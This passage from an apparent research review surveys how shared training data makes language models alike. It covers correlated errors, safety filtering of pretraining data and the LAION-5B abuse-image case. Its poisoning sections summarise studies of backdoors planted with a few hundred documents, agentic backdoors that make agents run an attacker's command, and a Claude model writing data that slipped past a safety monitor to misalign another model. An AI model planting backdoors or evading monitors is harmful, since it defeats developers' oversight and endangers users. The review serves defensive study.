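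These differences helped when the models' forecasts were combined. The researchers scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 each, even though Grok 4 was only the third best model alone. The researchers speculate that Grok 4's pretraining may have been distinctive, but they had no information about its data. All five models also used the same research process to gather evidence, which probably made their forecasts more alike than their training alone would have.

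Kim and colleagues' third dataset has the same weakness as Spiro's errors. They asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, rated some of the pairs by hand, and subtracted the human rating from each model's. The average correlation between two models' differences was about 0.65. If the human rater was unusually harsh on one applicant, every model would appear to err in that applicant's favor.

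They also simulated a labor market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Random ranking is a poor benchmark, however, because competent firms judging independently would also reject many of the same unsuitable people. The simulation does show that 20 models give a rejected applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

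### Open-ended answers

Questions without a right answer avoid some of these difficulties. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They compared answers using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), as Fortier and colleagues later did, so a score of 1 again means identical. Average similarity between the different models they compared ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

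In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor about time and reported that 25 models' answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Some models also wrote the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a weak baseline. Two metaphors about time share a subject, a language and a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. The researchers therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how the researchers separated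 the ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

Some of the original effect remains under the harder test. Pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them used a river. A river also appeared in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models, while the weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in only 3.3%. The models therefore converged on one main metaphor, with many rare alternatives. Time was also an unusually favorable example, because metaphors about it were among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

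They point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that always makes this comparison may be faithfully copying a human habit. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the problems of using embeddings and lacking a baseline. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each and counted exact matches. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. For trees, 95% of replies were *oak*, and oak was just as dominant without the one-word instruction. Asked to pick any word, the models answered *serendipity* 46% of the time.

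For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with published surveys of what people say first when they list members of a category. In 18 of the 20, the most common answer made up a larger share of the models' answers than of people's, with an average of 69% for models and 36% for people. Only 31% of people named an oak first when listing trees. The comparison isn't exact, because the surveys covered American undergraduates around 2004, who were making longer lists. The result also depends heavily on which people were surveyed. In one of the two exceptions, 66% of the students named the United States first when asked for a country, while the models named it in 2 of 820 answers.

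Exact matching also lets Parikh test whether models agree just because they repeat the most common word. The winning answer had the highest word frequency of the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had drawn answers in proportion to word frequency, the winner would have averaged 12% of replies instead of 63%. Models that don't give the winning answer also tend to agree on a substitute. For example, *mustard* made up 91% of the condiments that weren't *ketchup*.

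One-word answers don't show differences in style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied 25 measures of similarity to longer answers from 18 models. Each measure was scaled so that 1 means two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are as different as randomly chosen answers. The models scored 0.91 on similarity of embeddings, 0.34 on one measure of shared wording, and 0.12 on how they opened their answers, so they tend to say similar things in different words. People also rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, and their ratings agreed better with sentence-by-sentence matching than with embeddings of whole answers.

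Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Among the measures that changed clearly, 17 of 22 showed a model's own answers becoming more alike, while 14 of 21 showed different models' answers moving apart. The distance between families fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, but sentence matching showed them diverging by 9.6%. A claim that models are growing more alike therefore depends on the measure and doesn't follow from the finding that more accurate models share more errors.

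### Predicting which models fail together

People who want one model to catch another's mistakes need to know which differences between models make shared mistakes less likely. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in models' ordinary writing predict shared failures on unrelated exams. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured the differences with a file-compression program.

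Compression programs shorten a text by exploiting its patterns. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The distance between them is

distance = (size together − smaller size alone) ÷ larger size alone

where every size is measured after compression. Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they take 150 bytes together, the distance is 50 ÷ 120, or 0.42. If they share nothing and take 220 bytes, it is 1.

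Two texts can also seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled the characters of every answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the scrambled text. The remainder reflects the order of the characters, and therefore features such as recurring phrases and sentence patterns.

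They then gave the same 38 models ten other tests, five times each, and measured how often pairs gave the same wrong answer. Because some wrong options are chosen more often than others, their chance correction uses the other 36 models' wrong answers to each question to estimate how often two wrong models would match by chance. It still uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for all models still raise the score.

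Models that differed more in their writing tended to share fewer wrong answers. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. The effect is modest, with differences in writing accounting for roughly 5% of the remaining variation in rankings (the square of the correlation). Average corrected agreement fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the least different writing to 0.086 among those with the most different, but these averages make the effect look stronger because they hide the wide spread between individual pairs.

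Average agreement on wrong answers was almost the same for the pairs with the most and least similar meanings, as measured with embeddings (0.141 and 0.139). So the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured may be a poor predictor of whether models fail together.

But the result depends on the scrambling correction. Without it, greater compression distance went with slightly more shared failure. Tieman and Markou have a reasonable explanation for this reversal, but the reversal is still a good reason to repeat the study with other models. They did not test whether choosing models that write differently makes a panel more accurate.

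### Rival explanations

At least five things could make released models alike: common training data, similar post-training, distillation, convergence on the truth, and flawed test questions. The table shows how far each study can rule out the last three. None of the studies can rule out common training data or similar post-training.

| Study | Convergence on the truth | Flawed questions | Distillation |
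|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly, by counting only errors | No | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Mostly, by adjusting for accuracy | No | Only within one company |
| Spiro | Partly, by removing outcomes the models probably knew | Mostly, since the events had clear outcomes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues | Yes, since there is no single right answer | Yes | No |
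| Parikh | Yes, since many answers are right | Yes | No |
| Tieman and Markou | Mostly, by counting only errors | Partly, by allowing for tempting wrong answers | No |

The format of a question can produce a misleading pattern in models' answers, even if the question is sound. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together more than their overall skill would predict. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the content. It also depended mainly on one very small model, and most of what remained came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. One odd model can't explain an average over the thousands of pairs that Kim and colleagues studied, but letter preferences common to many models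 could contribute to it.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong options on graduate-level science questions more often than expected, even after allowing for each model's habits in choosing wrong answers. The check was small and exploratory, and an error in the answer key or a widespread misconception could produce the same result as shared training data.

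**Distillation.** The most suspicious pair in Kim and colleagues' data is Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. Training on the same general web text could hardly make separately built models match so closely, so a more direct connection seems likely, such as one company using the other's model. An average over many pairs can include pairs with undisclosed connections like this, and leaving out pairs from the same developer, as Goel and colleagues did, would not remove them.

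**Similar post-training.** Parikh's census gives the most direct evidence about when in training models become alike. It used public checkpoints from each training stage of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. The pretrained model gave the census's most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after instruction tuning and only to 57% after later stages. Some of the jump comes from the model learning to answer in one word. Parikh also found that the probabilities inside several pretrained models already ranked the eventual favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This fits the finding of Fortier and colleagues that instruction tuning amplifies preferences from pretraining.

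Training after pretraining can also make a model's answers less like those of other models. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 were built from the same pretrained model, but the newer version's answers were on average only about a third as likely as the older version's to match other models' answers. Most of the difference came from greater randomness in the newer version's answers, and the gap narrowed when Parikh asked each model for its single most likely reply.

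**Common data.** Parikh also searched for the source of *serendipity*. The pretrained OLMo 3.1 model never chose the word in 199 attempts, but it chose it 14% of the time after instruction tuning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples for that stage. In some of them, a simulated tool returns random words, most often *serendipity*. If other developers used similar examples, a shared post-training dataset could explain one of the census's strangest results. The link is only a correlation, however. Two smaller models never chose the word when Parikh tested them the same way, and later training reduced its share in the larger model to 2%.

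None of these studies measured how much training data any two models share, so none tests the prediction that pairs with more data in common make more of the same mistakes. Whether two models come from the same company is a poor substitute for that measurement, because a company's models also share engineers, methods and often a pretrained model. Researchers could run the test on models from the few developers who publish their training data. But those developers mostly start from Common Crawl, so even the least similar pairs would share a good deal of data, as in the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues.

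## Filtering and poisoning experiments: what common curation can change

Comparisons of finished models cannot isolate the effect of training data, but researchers can change the data deliberately and measure the effect. Some have removed dangerous material before training to test whether this reduces the model's knowledge of it. Others have added harmful material to find out how little of it can corrupt a model. These experiments are relevant to shared data because one team's good safety filter on a widely used corpus might benefit every model trained on it, but a fault in the corpus would also reach all of those models.

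### How a safety filter works

A safety filter has to check hundreds of millions of documents, so it makes sense to start with a test that takes little compute and use a more demanding one only on suspicious documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter in detail. The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted to stop models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

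Their filter starts with a keyword screen. The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dangerous topics, then dropped the terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. This cleared 91.6% of the documents with text search alone.

A classifier then estimates how likely each document flagged by the keyword screen is to be dangerous. The classifier is a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labeled examples. The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A page on pruning apple trees would pass the keyword screen. A news story about bird flu might contain two keywords and go to the classifier, which should score it below the threshold.

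Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computing as training one model, so ten developers who shared it would save little on computing. They would save more on expert labor, since the labeled papers came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They could also share the cost of checking that the filter works, which requires training models with and without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

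### Removing biological knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from a deduplicated version of DCLM. Other developers also use DCLM, so they could apply the same filter to data they already have. The researchers tested the keyword screen alone, which removes every document it flags, and the keyword screen followed by the classifier. They applied these separately to the pretraining data and the smaller midtraining mix.

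To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when shown only the answer choices. They also ran a version in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

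| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
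| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the filtered models rated answers separately, they did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed between 35% and 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from eliminating implausible options. General ability barely declined. The four filtered models had similar scores, which makes it less likely that the results are a fluke of one training run.

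Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on harmful text. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the removed topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either. The same training quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

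Ten thousand training steps is not much work for a determined attacker. The researchers' own attempts to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips. They suggest that collecting good training text would be harder, especially text about real weapons rather than the milder substitute used in their tests.

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models did well because they could still understand material they had never learned. A model that can search the web could find such material itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood further training together with supplied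 text. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution when it is insufficient by itself for open-weight models.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. When other teams removed toxic and other harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on that text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. A shared filter could therefore reasonably target virology, but it would be a poor substitute for each developer's own training in how a model should respond.

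These results may not hold for the largest models, but the early evidence is encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering reduced ability on the removed subject more in the larger models, according to a summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The protein study also notes that developers of biological models already rely on filtering. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

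### Smaller effects at Anthropic and Moonshot

Anthropic tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it lowered a model's score on dangerous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

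(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. Mathematics results varied too much to show a clear pattern across filter thresholds. The reduction in dangerous knowledge is close to the low end of what O'Brien and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. But the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering a model that knows much more. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

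The researchers compared six classifiers on test documents. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that followed written instructions about what to flag. It scored 0.96 on a measure that combines recall (the proportion of dangerous documents caught) with precision (the proportion of flagged documents that are dangerous). A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small one and tried adding the large one as a second step.

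The two-step filter was worse than the small classifier alone, and the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages. The operator of a shared filter would need to train models on the filtered data before recommending the filter, because a good score on sample documents could mislead every developer who relied on it.

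The most prominent recent example of safety filtering concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
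| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

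The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot AI removed the material late. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company removed security content from a general midtraining mix and security tasks from reinforcement learning (training through rewards). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The result therefore doesn't show what filtering a corpus from the start would do.

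Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology. Nobody can deduce the properties of a particular virus from general reasoning, but a good enough programmer can often work out how a program might fail. Moonshot kept general coding tasks because customers want a model that writes code, and those tasks probably taught the model much of its hacking skill. Anthropic similarly warns, in its work on switching dangerous abilities on and off, that some of them may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

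### What a shared filter would miss and what it would lose

A simple calculation shows the tradeoff between removing dangerous documents and keeping harmless ones. The *false-positive rate* is the proportion of harmless documents that a filter removes by mistake. Then

dangerous documents missed = documents × proportion dangerous × (1 − recall)

harmless documents lost = documents × proportion harmless × false-positive rate

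O'Brien and colleagues used about 400 million documents for pretraining. Their keyword screen caught 98% of dangerous documents in tests and flagged 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. The loosest version of their complete filter removed 0.94% of the corpus. Suppose a shared corpus has 400 million documents and these rates apply to it. Assume also that 1 in 1,000 documents is dangerous and that the classifier correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous documents that reach it.

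| | Keyword screen alone | Keyword screen and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 88.2% |
| False-positive rate | 8.3% | 0.85% |
| Dangerous documents removed | 392,000 | 352,800 |
| Dangerous documents missed | 8,000 | 47,200 |
| Harmless documents lost | 33.3 million | 3.4 million |

The classifier keeps nearly 30 million harmless documents that would otherwise be removed, but almost six times as many dangerous ones get through. Even with the classifier, the filter removes about ten harmless documents for every dangerous one, because dangerous documents are so rare. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, where a large proportion of the documents were dangerous, about half of those flagged by the keyword screen were dangerous, compared with only 1.2% in this example. If 1 document in 10,000 were dangerous, the filter would miss a tenth as many dangerous documents but remove about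 the same number of harmless ones.

The screen's recall may also be lower on the open web than the reported figure. O'Brien and colleagues designed the screen for an English corpus and tested it mostly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Dangerous advice in a casual forum post might use none of the technical terms, and a page in Turkish might contain few of the English keywords. Screening a multilingual corpus such as FineWeb2 would require much more than this English keyword list.

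The keyword screen would also remove more harmless text from some subjects than from others. Its keywords include ordinary medical terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so it would remove many pages about medicine but almost none about gardening. A developer of a medical chatbot might reasonably reject a filter that the developer of a coding assistant would hardly notice. Rathi and Radford's method might reduce the loss, because it filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026) explores using the dangerous text in periodic training updates that make the subject harder for the finished model to learn later.

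Counting documents also understates how much dangerous knowledge gets through, because several documents may contain the same fact. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in ten documents and the two-stage filter has an independent 11.8% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 72%. One copy may not be enough for a model to learn the fact, but a filter that removes 88% of the documents could still leave far more than 12% of the facts.

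### One filter or several

Suppose five developers use this corpus. They could all use the same two-stage filter, or each could build a different one that is equally accurate and makes errors independent of the others'. They could also pool their five filters and remove any document that at least one filter flags.

| | One shared filter | Five separate filters | Five pooled filters |
|---|---|---|---|
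| Dangerous documents each model trains on | 47,200 | 47,200 | 9 |
| Dangerous documents that reach at least one model | 47,200 | 186,000 | 9 |
| Dangerous documents that reach all five models | 47,200 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless documents each model loses | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 16.7 million |
| Harmless documents all five models lose | 3.4 million | Almost none | 16.7 million |

For dangerous knowledge, it is an advantage if all the models lack the same information, which is the reverse of the earlier argument for variety. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try all five models and needs only one that has the missing information. With separate filters, about 186,000 dangerous documents reach at least one model, four times as many as with a shared filter.

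Using different filters still helps preserve harmless knowledge. If a shared filter wrongly removes the best page about a rare disease, much as C4's word list removed harmless pages, no model learns from that page. With separate filters, at least one developer's model probably will.

Pooling the filters looks much safer than either alternative, though it loses five times as much text. But that safety depends heavily on the filters making independent errors, which is unlikely in practice because developers copy one another's rules and train classifiers on similar examples. If half of each filter's misses came from a common blind spot, such as a language that none of them covers, at least 23,600 dangerous documents would get past all five. Chen and colleagues also found that flagging documents that matched a list of dangerous names, in addition to those their classifier flagged, did not consistently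 improve results. A shared filter would therefore gain most from contributors with different languages and expertise.

If just one of the five developers skipped the filter, all 400,000 dangerous documents would still reach at least one model. Developers already differ in what they remove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves more tailored detection of individual harms for the future. Filtering published corpora for safety by default would cover developers who, like the makers of OPEN-1B, use them without filtering again.

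Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI reused its existing filter for weapons-related material when it trained an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the companies' filters have in common or which dangerous documents all of them miss.

Publishing a filtered corpus also carries a risk, because anyone could compare it with Common Crawl's raw pages and get a rough list of what the filter removed as dangerous. That material might give attackers the training text that O'Brien and colleagues hope they will find hard to collect. The researchers released their code and models but withheld their filtered pretraining data as a precaution. A publisher could make the comparison less revealing by applying safety and quality filters together, since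 most of the missing pages would then be spam or poor writing.

Whoever runs the filter would also have considerable power over what models learn. *Position* (2026), a paper about how alignment research could help censors, points out that someone who filters public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. A keyword screen that removes pages about a virus could just as easily remove pages about a massacre or a political movement. Publishing the rules would help developers notice such abuse, but it would also help people write dangerous pages that avoid the keywords. A compromise would be to publish the categories and let independent reviewers inspect the details. Part of the problem is deciding who should run a shared filter, which depends more on institutions than on experiments.

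### How little poison is enough

Filtering is meant to keep dangerous material out of a corpus. In data poisoning, someone adds material to the corpus so that models trained on it misbehave. The attacker's goal is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular word.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have poisoned ten popular shared datasets at the time. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in the first or 70,000 in the second. They notified the maintainers and recommended low-overhead defenses.

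In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a model takes roughly the same number of documents however large the training corpus is. Researchers had previously described the danger as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger corpora were safer. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data, intended to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

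One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of settings, and 250 poisoned documents were reliably enough to create the backdoor. This backdoor depended little on the training run, unlike the weaknesses in the jailbreak experiment. Developers who train separately on the same poisoned corpus could therefore end up with the same backdoor, even if their models otherwise fail in different ways.

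The results do not show that 250 documents can corrupt any model in any way. Souly and colleagues trained models to write gibberish, which is a simple behavior, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. The largest models tested were also much smaller than today's leading ones. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, with 18.5 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 70 times more diluted than in the largest experiment.

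A later study tested a more harmful behavior and included post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, replacing up to 0.1% with poisoned text. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. They counted the attack as successful if an agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate rose with model size:

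| Parameters | Attack success with 0.1% poisoned text |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

At 0.1% of the training data, the poison came to about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Some attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model still succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. The results therefore support their warning that small amounts can matter, but not a universal threshold of 250 documents.

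The backdoor would also have been hard to notice. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the attacker's command, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests. A developer who checked a new corpus by training a small model on it and measuring the model's general ability would have missed it.

### Whether ordinary curation catches poison

Planted text must survive curation to affect a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this using real Common Crawl pages and filters from a recent open corpus, without putting anything on live websites. It estimates that outsiders could get text into the final corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages. Wikipedia, the target in earlier studies, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in that corpus.

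The filters did not single out the planted text. After text extraction, 5.5% of the pages containing it survived, compared with 7.2% of the same kinds of pages with their original text, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Quality filters look for fluent, informative writing, and a false claim can be both. Having a language model rewrite the pages, as NVIDIA did for part of Nemotron-CC, would not solve the problem either, because in a separate test about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning after rewriting.

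Text planted in a training corpus does not necessarily change the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor. The pretrained models shifted toward the favored company, but instruction tuning on clean data removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found instead that larger models were more likely to keep a planted backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues planted a specific response to a trigger, so neither trend necessarily holds for poisoning in general.

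Screening for harmful content also has limits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

An attacker needs fewer poisoned documents to reach many developers when those developers share a corpus. If ten developers train on the whole of a corpus that contains 250 poisoned documents, each trains on all 250. If each developer instead independently kept a tenth of the web's pages, each would get about 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker could compensate by planting more pages, so varied selection makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. It would also help less if the developers used similar quality filters, since the same planted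 pages would tend to survive.

Sharing can also make defense against poisoning more efficient. Ten developers could jointly pay for one careful inspection of a common corpus instead of each paying for a superficial one. A researcher who found a poisoned page would know to tell the corpus's publisher, who could remove it from the next version, although that would not repair models already trained on the page.

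## Case reports: faults and corrections in widely used datasets

Four well-documented cases show how much corrections to shared data achieve in practice. They involve links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, pirated books in the Pile, a crude word filter in C4, and news articles that publishers want Common Crawl to delete.

These four episodes can't show how common such faults are. Outsiders could find the faults because the datasets were public, and journalists covered them because they were serious. A company's private corpus might contain the same material without outsiders knowing, and publishers of open corpora probably fix many small faults that never make the news. Estimating a rate would require inspecting a random sample of corpora, including private ones, using the same method for each. Case reports are more useful for tracing how a fault spreads and how far its correction reaches.

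### LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B in 2022 for training image models. The dataset has about 5.85 billion entries drawn from Common Crawl, each pairing a link to an image with text. It contains no images, so each user has to download them from the original websites. Users therefore ended up with their own collections, which LAION could not inspect or change.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links in LAION's dataset led to known images of child sexual abuse (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). Most US institutions may not legally view such images, even to verify them. Researchers instead compare the files' hashes (digital fingerprints) with those of known abuse images, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The investigation confirmed 1,008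 working links to abuse or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million entries. LAION had filtered the dataset for this material before releasing it, but the filters missed these links.

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid them. The best-known model trained on LAION-5B is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer, Stability AI, helped fund the dataset. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Google also used LAION data for the first version of its Imagen model, although that data came from the earlier LAION-400M. The number of links doesn't show how much these images affected what any model could generate.

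LAION withdrew the dataset on the day Thiel's report came out and urged users to delete or clean their copies. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before the report, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have given LAION time to prepare a fix, but it would not have brought back the copies people had already downloaded.

The repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, came out eight months later. Two child-protection groups, the UK's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16.2 million hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and Thiel supplied more. LAION found and removed 2,236 matches, including the original 1,008. It could do this without opening any images because it had already computed a hash for every image in early 2023. Those hashes were a defense against data poisoning,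 which LAION added after Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could replace the images behind the links.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images, because many of the matched links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that LAION's partners already knew about, and the type of hash LAION used would miss resized copies of those images.

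Anyone could compare the old and new datasets, so removing only the illegal links would have revealed which ones they were. LAION avoided this by also removing about 65 million entries that its image classifier and a keyword filter had both flagged as suspicious. About one in 29,000 removed entries was one of the illegal links. People who still have the old dataset can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which links were illegal.

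Laboratories still have to choose to switch to the corrected version of a dataset. When LAION released its new version, it was still urging them to stop using the old one.

Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. Around the time Re-LAION-5B came out, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but other users had already downloaded it and copies remained available.

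### The Pile and Books3

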